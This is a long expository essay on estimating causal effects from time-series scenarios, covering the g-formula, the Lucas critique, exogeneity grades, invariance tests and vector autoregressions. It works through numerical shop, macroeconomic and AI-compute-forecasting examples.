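The simple comparison comes out too low because the manager mostly repeats the discount when the shop is quiet. Comparing equally busy periods corrects for this but leaves out the visitors the first discount attracted. In *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) instead weight each observation by the inverse of the probability of the treatment it received. The weights remove the association between visitor numbers and the later discount without holding visitor numbers fixed.

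For longer plans, Dawid and Didelez work backward from the final outcome, averaging over what might happen at each step. The analyst can get the same answer by simulating forward, which means dropping the driver's equation, imposing the planned path, and running the fitted equations for the other series. In the first section's one-driver model, this produces the same differences as the ordinary recursion. The recursion therefore remains correct for a path that head office imposes, provided stability holds, even if slow sales would otherwise lead to markdowns.

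The method also handles interventions that follow a rule, such as starting HIV treatment when a patient's immune cell count falls below a threshold. Eichler and Didelez left sequences of interventions as an open question in their 2007 paper and took it up in *On Granger causality and the effect of interventions in time series*.

Besides stability, the g-formula requires what Dawid and Didelez call positivity, which means that any history that could arise under the plan could also have arisen under the old regime. If the manager never discounted two weeks running, the records contain no data on the second week of a lasting discount. A linear model will still produce a forecast for that week, but the forecast depends on the assumption that the same linear relationship holds there.

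*A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2025) points out that holding a driver fixed can also destabilize a system. It distinguishes adding a constant amount to a variable each period, which leaves the system's dynamics unchanged, from forcing the variable toward a chosen value, which changes them. Suppose that each point of excess inflation becomes 1.05 points the next quarter, and that each point of the interest rate above its normal level reduces that by 0.5 points. If the central bank raises the rate by half a point for every point of excess inflation, each point becomes 1.05 − 0.25 = 0.8 points the next quarter, so the excess dies out. If a scenario holds the rate at its normal level, the excess grows by 5% a quarter and doubles in about 14 quarters. That growth is a real consequence of the scenario, because the bank's reaction kept inflation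 stable.

### When a common cause is missing

When the common cause is unrecorded, the analyst can still identify the effect through a mediator that meets the front-door criterion. Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer, where an unobserved gene might encourage both. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene does not affect tar directly, the analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on tar, estimate the effect of tar on cancer while adjusting for smoking, and combine the two.

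The criterion also works for time series, but the analyst has to know that it applies. Take the sales equation with coefficients 0.9 and −0.25 again, but suppose that it arose because the manager tends to discount two weeks before a rival's planned sale, rather than because of a local event. Nobody recorded the rival's plans. The −0.25 then reflects the rival's sale, and the front-door calculation leaves it out, giving an effect of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The coefficient could also reflect customers who stocked up during the discount and bought less afterwards, in which case it belongs in the total effect.

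| Source of the −0.25 | Effect of one point of discount on sales two weeks later |
|---|---|
| An unrecorded event raises visitors, then sales | 0.20 |
| Customers stocked up during the discount | 0.20 |
| The manager discounts before a rival's sale | 0.45 |

With normally distributed errors and suitable variances, all three stories give the same joint distribution of discounts, visitors and sales. A longer record would therefore not help the analyst choose between 0.20 and 0.45, and someone has to find out how the manager sets discounts.

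### Economies, climates and assumed diagrams

The definition of an effect requires only an intervention that someone could carry out. A central bank, for example, sets its interest rate, even if it never does so at random. The theorems are meant to find the effect without an experiment, so the approach isn't ruled out in economics or climate science just because nobody can rerun a decade with a different interest rate or a cooler ocean.

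The objection is stronger for a variable that nobody sets. Eichler and Didelez themselves require that an intervention on the driver be possible, a question they say Granger did not consider. Warming the ocean by two different means might affect rainfall differently, so "the effect of a warmer ocean" is ambiguous until the analyst names the means. A what-if forecast for such a variable is easier to defend as a conditional forecast. Earth scientists have long used Granger tests, which do not refer to interventions. But besides missing effects within a single period, these tests have known problems when observations are too far apart in time, according to *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences*.

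A more serious objection is that the analyst has to assume the diagram. Pearl accepts this, saying that he aims to test whether such assumptions are sufficient to calculate an effect, not to validate them. The substantive assumptions in his diagrams are the missing arrows, each of which means that one variable is assumed not to affect another directly. The usual defence is that anyone who interprets a regression causally makes similar assumptions, and a diagram at least lets a critic dispute a particular one. That is a good answer to the charge that this approach assumes more than its rivals, but it is less help to an economist who has a few short series and no firm knowledge of what else affected them.

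Data can supply part of the diagram. *Causal inference with multiple time series* (2013), a review of Granger causality, sketches an algorithm that learns causal structure even when some variables are hidden. Such algorithms often assume faithfulness, which means roughly that effects never cancel so exactly that they leave no trace in the data. Li and colleagues describe this assumption as unverifiable.

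Stability is even harder to learn from the data. Dawid and Didelez point out that it concerns the relation between regimes, so data from only one regime can never establish it. Data from several regimes could test it, and some records span more than one, for example when a shop changes managers or a central bank changes its policy.

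## The view that the fitted relation must survive the change

The third view, which econometricians developed, holds that a scenario difference is an effect if the fitted relation is invariant, meaning that its parameters stay the same when somebody changes the driver. This view relies on records that span more than one regime, because parameters that stayed the same through earlier changes give some reason to expect that they will stay the same through the next one.

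The two shops in the first section have ordinary records that look alike, even though discounts have no effect in the shop near the fair. A change of regime can reveal this difference. Suppose head office adds two points to every discount in both shops, while the managers otherwise carry on as before. The fitted equation predicts an extra 1.0 in sales, or 100 units, in the first week. The shop where discounts work sells the extra 100 units. In the shop near the fair, the larger discounts don't change sales, so the equation's one-week forecasts are too high by 1.0 that week and every week afterwards.

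A change in the manager's habits can also reveal the difference. Suppose the manager near the fair makes discounts more random, raising the variance of the random part from 1 to 3. The crowd then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in discounts, and a new regression gives a coefficient of 0.25. In the shop where discounts work, the same change leaves the coefficient at 0.5.

### The Lucas critique

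The best-known argument against relying on fitted relations has nothing to do with common causes. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticized the way governments and central banks compared policies. They fitted a system of equations to past data, entered alternative paths for taxes or the money supply, and read off the results. Lucas writes the system as

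y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

where y describes the economy, x contains the policy variables, e is a random disturbance and θ stands for the fitted parameters. The comparison makes sense only if θ stays the same whichever path x takes. Lucas argued that it usually won't, because θ summarizes the decisions of people who look ahead. A firm buys a machine partly because of the taxes it expects to pay later, and a new policy gives it reason to expect something different.

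One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14% a year, the rates Lucas uses. The machine is worth 85 at the end of the year, so a year's use costs the firm 100 × 1.14 − 85 = 29. A 10% credit lowers the purchase price to 90. If everyone expects the credit to last, a new machine will also cost 90 next year, so the used one will be worth only 76.5. A year's use then costs 90 × 1.14 − 76.5 = 26.1. If everyone expects the credit to end within the year, the used machine will still be worth 85, and a year's use costs only 90 × 1.14 − 85 = 17.6.

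Firms that think the credit may return also behave differently while it is off, because a future credit would reduce the value of machines they buy today. The table applies Lucas's formula to three policies.

| What firms expect | Year's cost with the credit off | Year's cost with the credit on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit rarely comes, but once offered it is permanent | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
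| The credit lasts a year and returns after about five | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| The credit switches on and off in alternate years | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, the stock of machines firms want rises in proportion to the reduction. Switching on the five-yearly credit therefore has about 4.5 times the effect of introducing a permanent one, and switching on the alternating credit has about 7 times the effect. The standard estimates at the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every tax change as permanent.

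The driver is a 10% credit in all three rows, so a what-if tool whose only input is the size of the credit would give the same forecast for each. In this example the credit does raise investment, and no common cause is involved. The forecast fails because the coefficient describes how firms respond under one particular policy.

Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, which at the time seemed to offer governments more output and employment in exchange for higher inflation. In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in the price of its own product. If inflation averages 2%, output will be high in years when inflation reaches 4%, and a regression will find a stable trade-off. But a government that aims for 4% every year gains no extra output once firms expect 4%. The regression would still predict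 a gain, because its intercept reflects the old 2% average.

Lucas did not deny that the models of his day forecast well. He pointed out that forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and adjusted the intercepts whenever recent errors were consistently in one direction. Those habits make sense if the parameters drift. A model with drifting parameters can forecast the next quarter accurately but still be useless for comparing policies over a decade.

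A policy change can alter a fitted relation immediately, so even a short scenario can fail. Lucas's example is an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. Households hardly change their spending, so the share of disposable income they spend jumps at once, and a forecast that relies on the old share is wrong from the start. Lucas thought economists could hope to forecast the effects of a new policy only if it followed a rule the public understood, because people's expectations would then be predictable.

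The critique shows that parameters can change, but not that the change will be large in a given case. The factor of 4.5 comes from a model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic lag to reduce it somewhat. Some macroeconomists reply that modest or unexpected policy moves may not change people's expectations about the policy rule, an argument covered under the fourth view. Hendry and his colleagues treat invariance as a hypothesis to test.

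### Three grades of exogeneity

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard provided the terms for such tests in *Exogeneity* (1983). They split the joint behaviour of target and driver into two parts:

P(y(t), x(t) | past) = P(y(t) | x(t), past; a) · P(x(t) | past; c)

The first part, with parameters a, is the forecasting equation for the target. The second part, with parameters c, describes how the driver gets its value, for example through a manager's habits. The grades of exogeneity define when an analyst can ignore the second part.

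| Grade | What it requires | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The quantity of interest depends only on a, and knowing c would not narrow down a | Estimate the target equation alone |
| Strong | Weak exogeneity, and the target does not Granger-cause the driver | Forecast the target several periods ahead, given a path for the driver |
| Super | Weak exogeneity, and a stays the same when c changes | Run what-if forecasts for a changed policy |

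Whether a variable is weakly exogenous depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate. Near the fair, the discount is weakly exogenous for the forecasting coefficient of 0.5, because the sales equation alone is enough to estimate it, but not for the effect of a discount, which is zero and cannot be calculated from the parameters of that equation.

Forecasts several periods ahead need strong exogeneity. Suppose that in the one-driver model, with b1 = 0.5 and L = 0.3, the manager sets next week's discount equal to this week's shortfall in sales. An outsider who learns in advance that next week's discount will be 2 can infer that sales this week will be 2 below normal, and 0.3 of that shortfall will carry over. The correct forecast for next week is therefore 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. An analyst who enters the discount of 2 but assumes normal sales this week gets 1.0. That forecast would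 be correct if head office imposed the discount, because the discount would then give no information about this week's sales.

In this example, discounts can be super exogenous without being strongly exogenous. Near the fair, however, discounts are strongly exogenous for the forecasting coefficient, because past sales don't help to forecast them, but they are not super exogenous, because that coefficient changes when the manager's habits change. So even if a Granger test finds no feedback from sales to discounts, the forecast may not hold under a new policy.

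*Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) applies the three grades to policy models and discusses what they imply for the Lucas critique. If a driver is super exogenous for a policy change, the critique does not apply to that change. It may still apply to others, since firms that respond predictably to small tax changes may respond differently to a new kind of tax. Super exogeneity closely resembles Dawid and Didelez's stability assumption, which also requires the target's distribution, given the driver and the past, to stay the same.

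### What a significant scenario adds

Analysts often put error bands around a scenario and call it significant if the bands exclude the baseline. In a linear model with one driver, this only repeats the test on the driver's coefficient (see the first section). Hendry and Pretis show that the size of the change doesn't affect significance over longer horizons either. The ratio of the scenario difference to its standard error does change a little with the horizon, because L is also an estimate. In their example, it falls from about 3.5 in the first period to 3.0 in the long run.

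Climate economists often run a model on many possible temperature paths. The spread between the paths widens the error bands, so the scenario difference can look insignificant even when the coefficient is clearly not zero. Hendry and Pretis conclude that a test on such a scenario is no more informative than a test on the coefficient.

### When a second input is linked to the driver

Hendry and Pretis then ask when the scenario difference equals the real one. Other inputs cancel from the calculation if the change in the driver leaves them alone. If they respond to it, the analyst has to know how. Suppose that sales depend on the discount x and on a second input m, and that in past data m moves with x:

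y(t) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.4·m(t) + 0.3·y(t−1) + error

m(t) = 0.5·x(t) + error

An analyst who leaves m out gets a coefficient of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 on the discount. For a discount two points deeper, this smaller model gives a first-week difference of 1.4. The full model gives 1.0 if the analyst holds m on its baseline path.

Let m be radio advertising, which the manager usually buys along with deeper discounts. Head office orders the two extra points but leaves the advertising budget unchanged. The true difference is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the full model is correct. In the model without advertising, the discount coefficient includes sales that the advertising brought in, which is the usual omitted-variable error.

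Now let m be the number of visitors, and suppose that discounts attract them. Two extra points of discount bring one more unit of visitors, which adds 0.4 to sales, so the true difference in sales is 1.4. The full model gives 1.0, even though its sales equation is exactly right, because it holds the number of visitors fixed when that number is a mediator. The model without visitors gives 1.4 because its larger discount coefficient includes their contribution. An analyst can also get 1.4 by keeping both the sales and visitor equations and letting the visitor equation raise m.

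The link between discounts and visitors may weaken once head office intervenes, perhaps because customers tire of constant offers. If a point of discount now brings 0.2 units of visitors instead of 0.5, the true difference is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.16, and both models are wrong. This calculation assumes that the shop starts from its usual discount. If the discount was already three points above usual, the shop also loses some of the visitors those three points used to attract, and the difference is only 0.8. The starting level now affects the answer, although it cancels when the parameters stay fixed.

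Finally, the discount's own coefficient may change. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while visitors respond as before, the true difference is (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 2 = 0.8.

| What happens when the discount deepens by two points | True difference | Full model, second input held fixed | Model without the second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second input stays on its path | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| The second input responds as it did before | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
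| The second input responds less than before | 1.16 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| The discount's own coefficient falls | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Each model gives the same answer in every row because the records before the change are the same. Accuracy on past data doesn't help the analyst choose between the models either. As long as nobody intervenes, leaving out m makes the forecast errors more variable but does not bias them. If both error terms have a variance of 1, the variance of the one-week forecast error rises from 1 to 1.16. A forecasting contest in which entrants know m would therefore favour the full model, even though it gives the correct difference in only one row of the table.

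Hendry and Pretis do not recommend small models in general. Leaving out a mediator gives exactly the right total effect only because the equations are linear and the link still holds after the change. A model that omits some relevant inputs and keeps others will usually be biased.

They also simulate an intervention that people offset completely, so the outcome hardly changes even though the calculated scenario lies clearly above the baseline. They compare the offsetting to illegal parties and travel that undermine a lockdown. A scenario can also prompt people to change the policy it assumes. In 2020, suggestions that Britain's early approach to COVID-19 might lead to half a million deaths helped replace that approach with a policy of social isolation.

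### Testing invariance on past breaks

An analyst can check whether a relation survived earlier shifts in the driver. Hendry and Pretis use a two-stage test, which starts with a search for those shifts. The search, called step-indicator saturation, uses a step indicator for every possible date. Each indicator equals one up to its date and zero afterwards, so its coefficient measures how much the series' average moved at that date. There are too many indicators to fit at once, so in the simplest version the analyst fits half of them, keeps the significant ones, repeats this with the other half, and then tests the survivors together. A strict significance level keeps false alarms rare. With 145 indicators and a 0.5% level, about 0.7 would be significant by chance on average.

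In the second stage, the analyst adds the indicators kept from the first stage to the equation being tested for invariance and checks their joint significance with an F test. If the relation is invariant, a shift in the driver affects the outcome only through the driver, so the indicators add nothing. In the shop where discounts work, an indicator for the date of head office's order has a true coefficient of zero in the sales equation. In the shop near the fair, the indicator captures the 1.0 by which the equation overpredicts.

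Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, propose this test as a check on a policy model before anyone changes the policy. They distinguish a failure of invariance from an ordinary forecast failure. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, NASA's forecast of its arrival on the moon failed badly, but the explosion did not invalidate Newton's laws, which NASA used to bring the crew home. An unrelated recession can ruin a sales forecast without altering the effect of a discount. If the recession lowers sales by the same amount at every price, it shifts only the intercept, and its effect cancels when one scenario's forecast is subtracted from the other's. Correcting the intercept, as the forecasters Lucas described did, can therefore improve a forecast without changing the predicted difference between scenarios.

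A relation can pass this test without being causal. Suppose the manager near the fair follows the crowd so closely that the random part of the discount has a variance of only 0.01. The regression coefficient is then 0.99. If the fair grows and brings a crowd two units larger each week, discounts rise by 2, the equation predicts a sales increase of 1.98, and actual sales rise by 2. The forecast is off by only 0.02, yet a discount ordered by head office would still have no effect on sales. The break came from the common cause of discounts and sales rather than from an intervention. Castle and colleagues therefore require both a causal link and invariance.

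Past breaks may also differ from the planned change. A relation that survived small price changes may fail when the price is halved. Lucas thought it difficult or even impossible to work out what firms had expected of the American investment credit of 1962, because the policy was new. The test can also miss a change in slope that leaves the average almost unchanged. To look for such changes, Castle and colleagues multiply the step indicators by the model's variables.

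### British wages and Indonesian harvests

Hendry and Pretis apply the test to the share of British national income that goes to wages. Using annual data from 1861 to 2006, they regress the logarithm of the wage share on its previous value, unemployment and inflation. The coefficient on unemployment is −0.11, with a standard error of 0.06. When they drop inflation, the coefficient becomes −0.18, with the same standard error, and is significant at the 1% level.

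Their scenario lowers unemployment by two percentage points in each year of the Great Recession and its aftermath. The coefficients imply that the wage share would rise in the first year by about 0.2% in the model with inflation and by nearly 0.4% in the model without it. The model without inflation would be right if unemployment affected inflation in a stable way. The search finds four shifts in unemployment, after 1920, 1929, 1938 and 1977. Three of them are significant in the Phillips curve, the equation that links inflation to unemployment, and the joint test rejects invariance at the 0.1% level. The curve's failure here fits with Lucas's doubts.

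Keeping inflation in the model does not solve the problem. The larger model's typical error is 2.2%, about twice that of Jennifer Castle and Hendry's more detailed model of real wages. The detailed model passes tests of invariance and gives a much larger scenario difference than either simple model.

In the second application, the target is growth in Indonesia's agricultural output from 1962 to 2012, and the driver is temperature variability. Hendry and Pretis raise variability by 0.23, or two standard deviations. With rainfall held fixed, annual growth falls by 1.7 percentage points. But years with more variable temperatures have also had less rain. Including that link adds 0.9 points to the fall, for a total of 2.6. A model that leaves rainfall out gives the same total.

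Because this example concerns growth rates, Hendry and Pretis use indicators for single years instead of steps. They find unusually variable temperatures in 1963, 1982, 1994 and 1997. The joint test on the rainfall equation does not reject invariance (p = 0.41), and they conclude that 1.7 points probably understates the damage.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If rainfall had not responded at all to the temperature shocks in those four years, the indicators would have shown gaps of about 3.8 to 5.5 units of rain. Their standard errors are close to 3, so none of the gaps would have been significant on its own, though a joint test has a better chance of detecting them. In addition, 1982 and 1997 had strong El Niño events, in which warming of the Pacific disturbs temperatures and brings drought to Indonesia. If El Niño causes both the variable temperatures and the lack of rain, the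 link between them will hold in every past El Niño, but it may not hold if greenhouse gases make temperatures more variable in some other way. The answer could then be closer to 1.7 than to 2.6.

### AI progress with less growth in computing power

Forecasts of artificial intelligence raise the same problem of a linked second input. Developers have trained AI models with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and analysts want to know what would happen if that growth slowed. The direct effect would be slower growth in the size of training runs. The second input is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same computing power. It might slow too, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

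Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a target called the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete with 50% success, measured by how long the tasks take people. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's computing power for research and training grew at nearly the same rate. Their model has two parts:

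growth of time horizon = g · (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

growth of algorithms = k · growth of experimental compute

Here g and k are constants, and the model assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total. If growth in computing power halves, algorithmic progress also halves. The time horizon then grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months.

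An analyst who assumed that algorithmic progress would continue at its past rate would forecast a much smaller slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have been worth about a 3.5-fold increase in computing power each year, roughly as much as the growth in computing power itself. If the two contribute equally, halving the growth rate of computing power alone cuts the growth rate of the time horizon by a quarter, so the horizon doubles about every nine months.

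For their main scenario, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI agents then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

One check on the model compares larger and smaller versions of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 language models, which share the same algorithms within each family. The time horizon rises with training compute roughly as the model predicts. This supports the direct effect of compute, but because the comparison holds algorithms constant, it cannot show whether they would improve more slowly with less compute. The historical record doesn't settle this either, because compute grew at a nearly constant rate throughout. There is no past slowdown on which to test whether the fitted relation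 would survive one.

Whether algorithmic progress depends on computing power matters more if algorithms have contributed most of the progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithms have dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose algorithms account for three-quarters of the growth. If they don't depend on computing power, halving the growth of computing power lengthens the doubling time only from seven months to eight. If they depend on it as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the doubling time still rises to 14 months. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that algorithmic progress would slow at least somewhat if computing power grew more slowly.

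Research labour could make up for some of the lost computing power, especially if AI systems do more of the work. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to their model and find that the original result holds if labour and computing power slow together. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, halving the computing power for research reduces the pace by 27% if labour stays the same. If labour doubles at the same time, the pace rises by about 7%.

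There is little agreement on how much AI labour already contributes. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to buy more computing power for researchers who become more productive, and that accounting for this brings the share below half. METR says its evidence is open to several interpretations, and Anthropic had most of the report's most informative parts removed before publication.

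Even a good estimate of these shares would come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power. If a company could no longer do so, its researchers would probably switch to experiments that use less computing power, and the exponent of 0.45 might change.

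## The view that what matters is which shock moves the variable

A central bank may raise its interest rate because demand is booming, and inflation then tends to rise too. It may also raise the rate by more than people would expect from economic conditions, and inflation then tends to fall. Macroeconomists who hold the fourth view therefore think "the effect of a higher interest rate" has no single value until the analyst says why the rate rose. They describe a scenario by its shocks, meaning the parts of each variable's movement that its past and the rest of the system do not explain.

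### Forecasting every series together

This approach began with Christopher Sims, whose 1972 test of Granger causality came up under the first view. His *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) attacked the large economic models that governments then used. To separate supply from demand, the models' builders assumed that some variables affect one but not the other. Weather in Brazil, for example, affects the supply of coffee but supposedly not American demand for it. Sims objected that Americans who read about a frost in Brazil might stock up on coffee before the price rises. He called the models' claims to have separated such relations "incredible".

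He also objected to how modelers chose their exogenous variables. One model, from the Federal Reserve Board and MIT, had more than 90 of them. Some, such as export volume, were treated as exogenous only because explaining them would have taken a lot of extra work. Others, such as federal spending, were treated as exogenous because they were policy variables, although policymakers plainly respond to the economy.

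Sims proposed treating no variable as exogenous by assumption. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts every series from the past values of all of them. With an interest rate r, inflation π and one lag, and leaving out the constants, it is

r(t) = a1·r(t−1) + a2·π(t−1) + u(t)

π(t) = b1·r(t−1) + b2·π(t−1) + v(t)

The analyst chooses only the series and the number of lags. Sims's model had six series (money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices) and four quarterly lags, so each equation had 24 slope coefficients. The errors u and v are usually correlated, because a boom or an oil crisis affects several series in the same quarter, so each error mixes several underlying shocks, which economists call structural shocks.

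### Imposing a path on one variable

The interest rate now has its own equation, so an analyst who wants it to follow a different path has to consider what would move it onto that path. Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Sims published a method for this in 1984. It finds the most likely set of future shocks that would put the rate on the chosen path, then calculates how those shocks would affect the other series.

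Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, give the calculation. Scale the shocks so that they are independent and each has a variance of 1, and list all the future ones in a vector ε. Let the matrix R contain the effect of each shock on the rate in each period, and let q be the gap between the chosen path and the baseline forecast. The method minimizes the sum of the squared shocks, subject to R′ε = q. The solution is

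ε = R(R′R)⁻¹q

Suppose one shock hits each quarter, and a shock of size one raises the rate by one point in that quarter and by half a point in the next. The analyst wants the rate to be one point above the baseline in the second quarter. The most likely shocks are 0.4 in the first quarter and 0.8 in the second, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 1. The forecast for the first quarter therefore changes too, even though the analyst imposed nothing on it. The simple recursion in the first section does not account for what the second-quarter rate implies about the first-quarter shock.

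Infinitely many other combinations of shocks would produce the same path. Waggoner and Zha simulate these too, which gives error bands around the forecast. Their method also allows for uncertainty about the coefficients, and it can keep the rate within a range instead of fixing it at exact values.

### Two answers for the same rise

A model without lags is enough to show what this method does and doesn't estimate. Measure the interest rate and inflation from their baseline forecasts, and let

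r = d + p

π = 0.5d − 0.5p

Here d is a demand shock with variance 4, and p is an independent policy shock with variance 1. The central bank raises the rate by one point for each unit of extra demand, and p is any departure from that rule.

Suppose an investor learns that the rate is one point higher than expected. The covariance of inflation and the rate is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the variance of the rate is 4 + 1 = 5. The investor should therefore expect inflation to be 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 points higher. The method of Doan, Litterman and Sims gives the same answer. Demand accounts for four-fifths of the variance of the rate, so the most likely shocks are d = 0.8 and p = 0.2, which together raise inflation by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points. But if the central bank raises the rate by one point through policy alone, p = 1, demand is unchanged, and inflation falls by 0.5 points.

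The conditional forecast of 0.3 would do well on a test of accuracy. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, study tests of whether such forecasts are biased and whether one model's forecasts are more accurate than another's. In this example, a forecaster who used the rates that actually occurred would make no systematic error, but a central banker who relied on the same number would conclude that raising rates causes inflation.

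The analyst observes only r and π, not d and p. In the data, r and π have variances of 5 and 1.25 and a covariance of 1.5, and several accounts of the economy fit those three numbers. Early users of VARs often chose an account by ordering the variables and assuming that each could affect only the later ones within the same period.

| Assumption about the same quarter | Effect on inflation of a one-point policy shock to the rate | Conditional forecast of inflation when the rate is one point higher |
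|---|---|---|
| The rate comes first, so every surprise in it is a policy shock | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Inflation comes first, so the rate responds to it but cannot affect it | 0 | +0.3 |
| Demand and policy both affect both variables, as in the equations above | −0.5 | +0.3 |

Waggoner and Zha prove that the pattern in the last two columns is general. How the analyst divides the errors into structural shocks affects a forecast that conditions on a particular shock, but not one that conditions on the path of a variable, as long as the division places no restrictions on the lags.

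The first row resembles the price puzzle, a result from early monetary VARs. When researchers treated surprises in the interest rate as policy shocks, they often found that prices rose after the central bank tightened policy. According to Leeper (1997), it is well documented that models of this type give responses at odds with traditional monetary theory. In 1992 Sims suggested that the puzzle arises because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, and they base that expectation partly on information the VAR lacks. Many researchers therefore added commodity prices, which tend to rise before consumer prices do.

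Adding the missing information would solve the problem in the example. Substituting p = r − d into the inflation equation gives π = d − 0.5r, so a regression that includes d estimates the effect correctly as −0.5. If the analyst has only an indicator that captures 80% of the variance of demand, the coefficient on the rate is about −0.06. The negative sign means the price puzzle is gone, but the estimate is only a ninth of the true effect. A response with the expected sign is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has isolated the policy shock.

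### Theory that the data cannot replace

Two papers in 1985 argued that VARs seemed independent of economic theory only because they relied on assumptions their users had not defended. Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, write that the question of how money affects income is not well posed if a single disturbance can move both, because the answer depends on which disturbance changed the money supply. Ordering the variables only assumes an answer, and theory must justify that assumption.

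Cooley and LeRoy reject the view, which some economists held, that the order matters only if changing it changes the results. If policy shocks in the example have a variance of 4 instead of 1, the covariance of the rate and inflation becomes 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. Both orders then give an effect of zero, although the true effect is still −0.5.

Cooley and LeRoy also deny that a Granger test can justify the causal reading. That reading requires the driver to be predetermined, meaning that it doesn't respond within the period to the other shocks that affect the target. In the example, past values don't help to forecast either series, so neither Granger-causes the other, but the interest rate still responds to demand in the same quarter. Cooley and LeRoy don't object to using VARs for forecasts, which are the same under every account that fits the data.

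Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, asks whether VARs can support causal conclusions without prior theory and answers "quite clearly no". He makes an exception for changes that somebody has already tried. Otherwise, the analyst has to argue that some of the past variation in the driver resembles the planned change. For example, weather forecasts regularly come before the weather, but whether they cause it depends on what would happen if someone forced the forecaster at gunpoint to predict sunshine. The forecaster's good health might stand in for the gun if it also led the forecaster to predict more sunshine. For money, Leamer cites Milton Friedman's use of wars, foreign events and changes in the Federal Reserve system, which altered the money supply for independent reasons.

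Leamer did not think the older models were much better, since their users also chose their assumptions rather freely. Sims (1986) argued in *Are Forecasting Models Usable for Policy Analysis?* that forecasting models are usable for that purpose. He agreed that every model used to make decisions needs identifying assumptions, and that the validity of such assumptions is always uncertain, but he claimed that with VARs analysts could measure that uncertainty. He then showed how to identify the shocks in a small monetary model. He thus conceded the critics' main point, because a VAR with identifying assumptions, known as a structural VAR, depends on theory. Economists still dispute whether particular assumptions are believable, such as those about how soon a central bank learns that output has fallen.

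### Interventions that do not change expectations

Leeper and Zha (2003) use assumptions of this kind in *Modest policy interventions*. They assume that the Federal Reserve can respond to the money supply and commodity prices within a month, but cannot yet see that month's output, consumer prices or unemployment. They also assume that those three variables respond to the interest rate only in later months. Leeper and Zha fit a six-variable VAR to American data from 1959 to 1998 and find that a policy shock that raises the rate lowers output after a short delay and consumer prices after about a year. The rate remains high for only about eight months. By 18 months it is well below its starting level because inflation is falling.

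Keeping the rate on any other path requires further shocks, even if the path is flat. In January 1994 the rate was about 3%. Holding it there for four months requires a small expansionary shock every month, because the model forecasts that the Federal Reserve will start tightening. The rate actually rose by one percentage point by May. Matching that path requires policy shocks of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.1 standard deviations, which Leeper and Zha consider a relatively small intervention.

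A long series of shocks in the same direction raises the problem that Lucas described, since people may decide that the central bank has adopted a new policy. Leeper and Zha separate the direct effects of an intervention, which occur while people's beliefs about policy stay the same, from what they call expectations-formation effects, which arise when those beliefs change. A VAR estimates only the direct effects. To judge whether the rest is likely to matter, they calculate a modesty statistic:

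M = Σ C(s)·e(K − s) / √(Σ C(s)²)

The sums run from s = 0 to K − 1, where K is the number of months in the forecast. C(s) is the effect on the target s months after a policy shock of one standard deviation, and e(1) to e(K) are the shocks in the scenario. The numerator is the direct effect, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that effect when policy shocks vary randomly as they usually do. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if M is well between −2 and 2.

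If the effect of each shock lasts at full strength, a shock of z standard deviations in each of 48 months gives M = 48z / √48, or about 6.9z. Shocks of only 0.3 standard deviations therefore bring M above 2, although none would look unusual in its own month.

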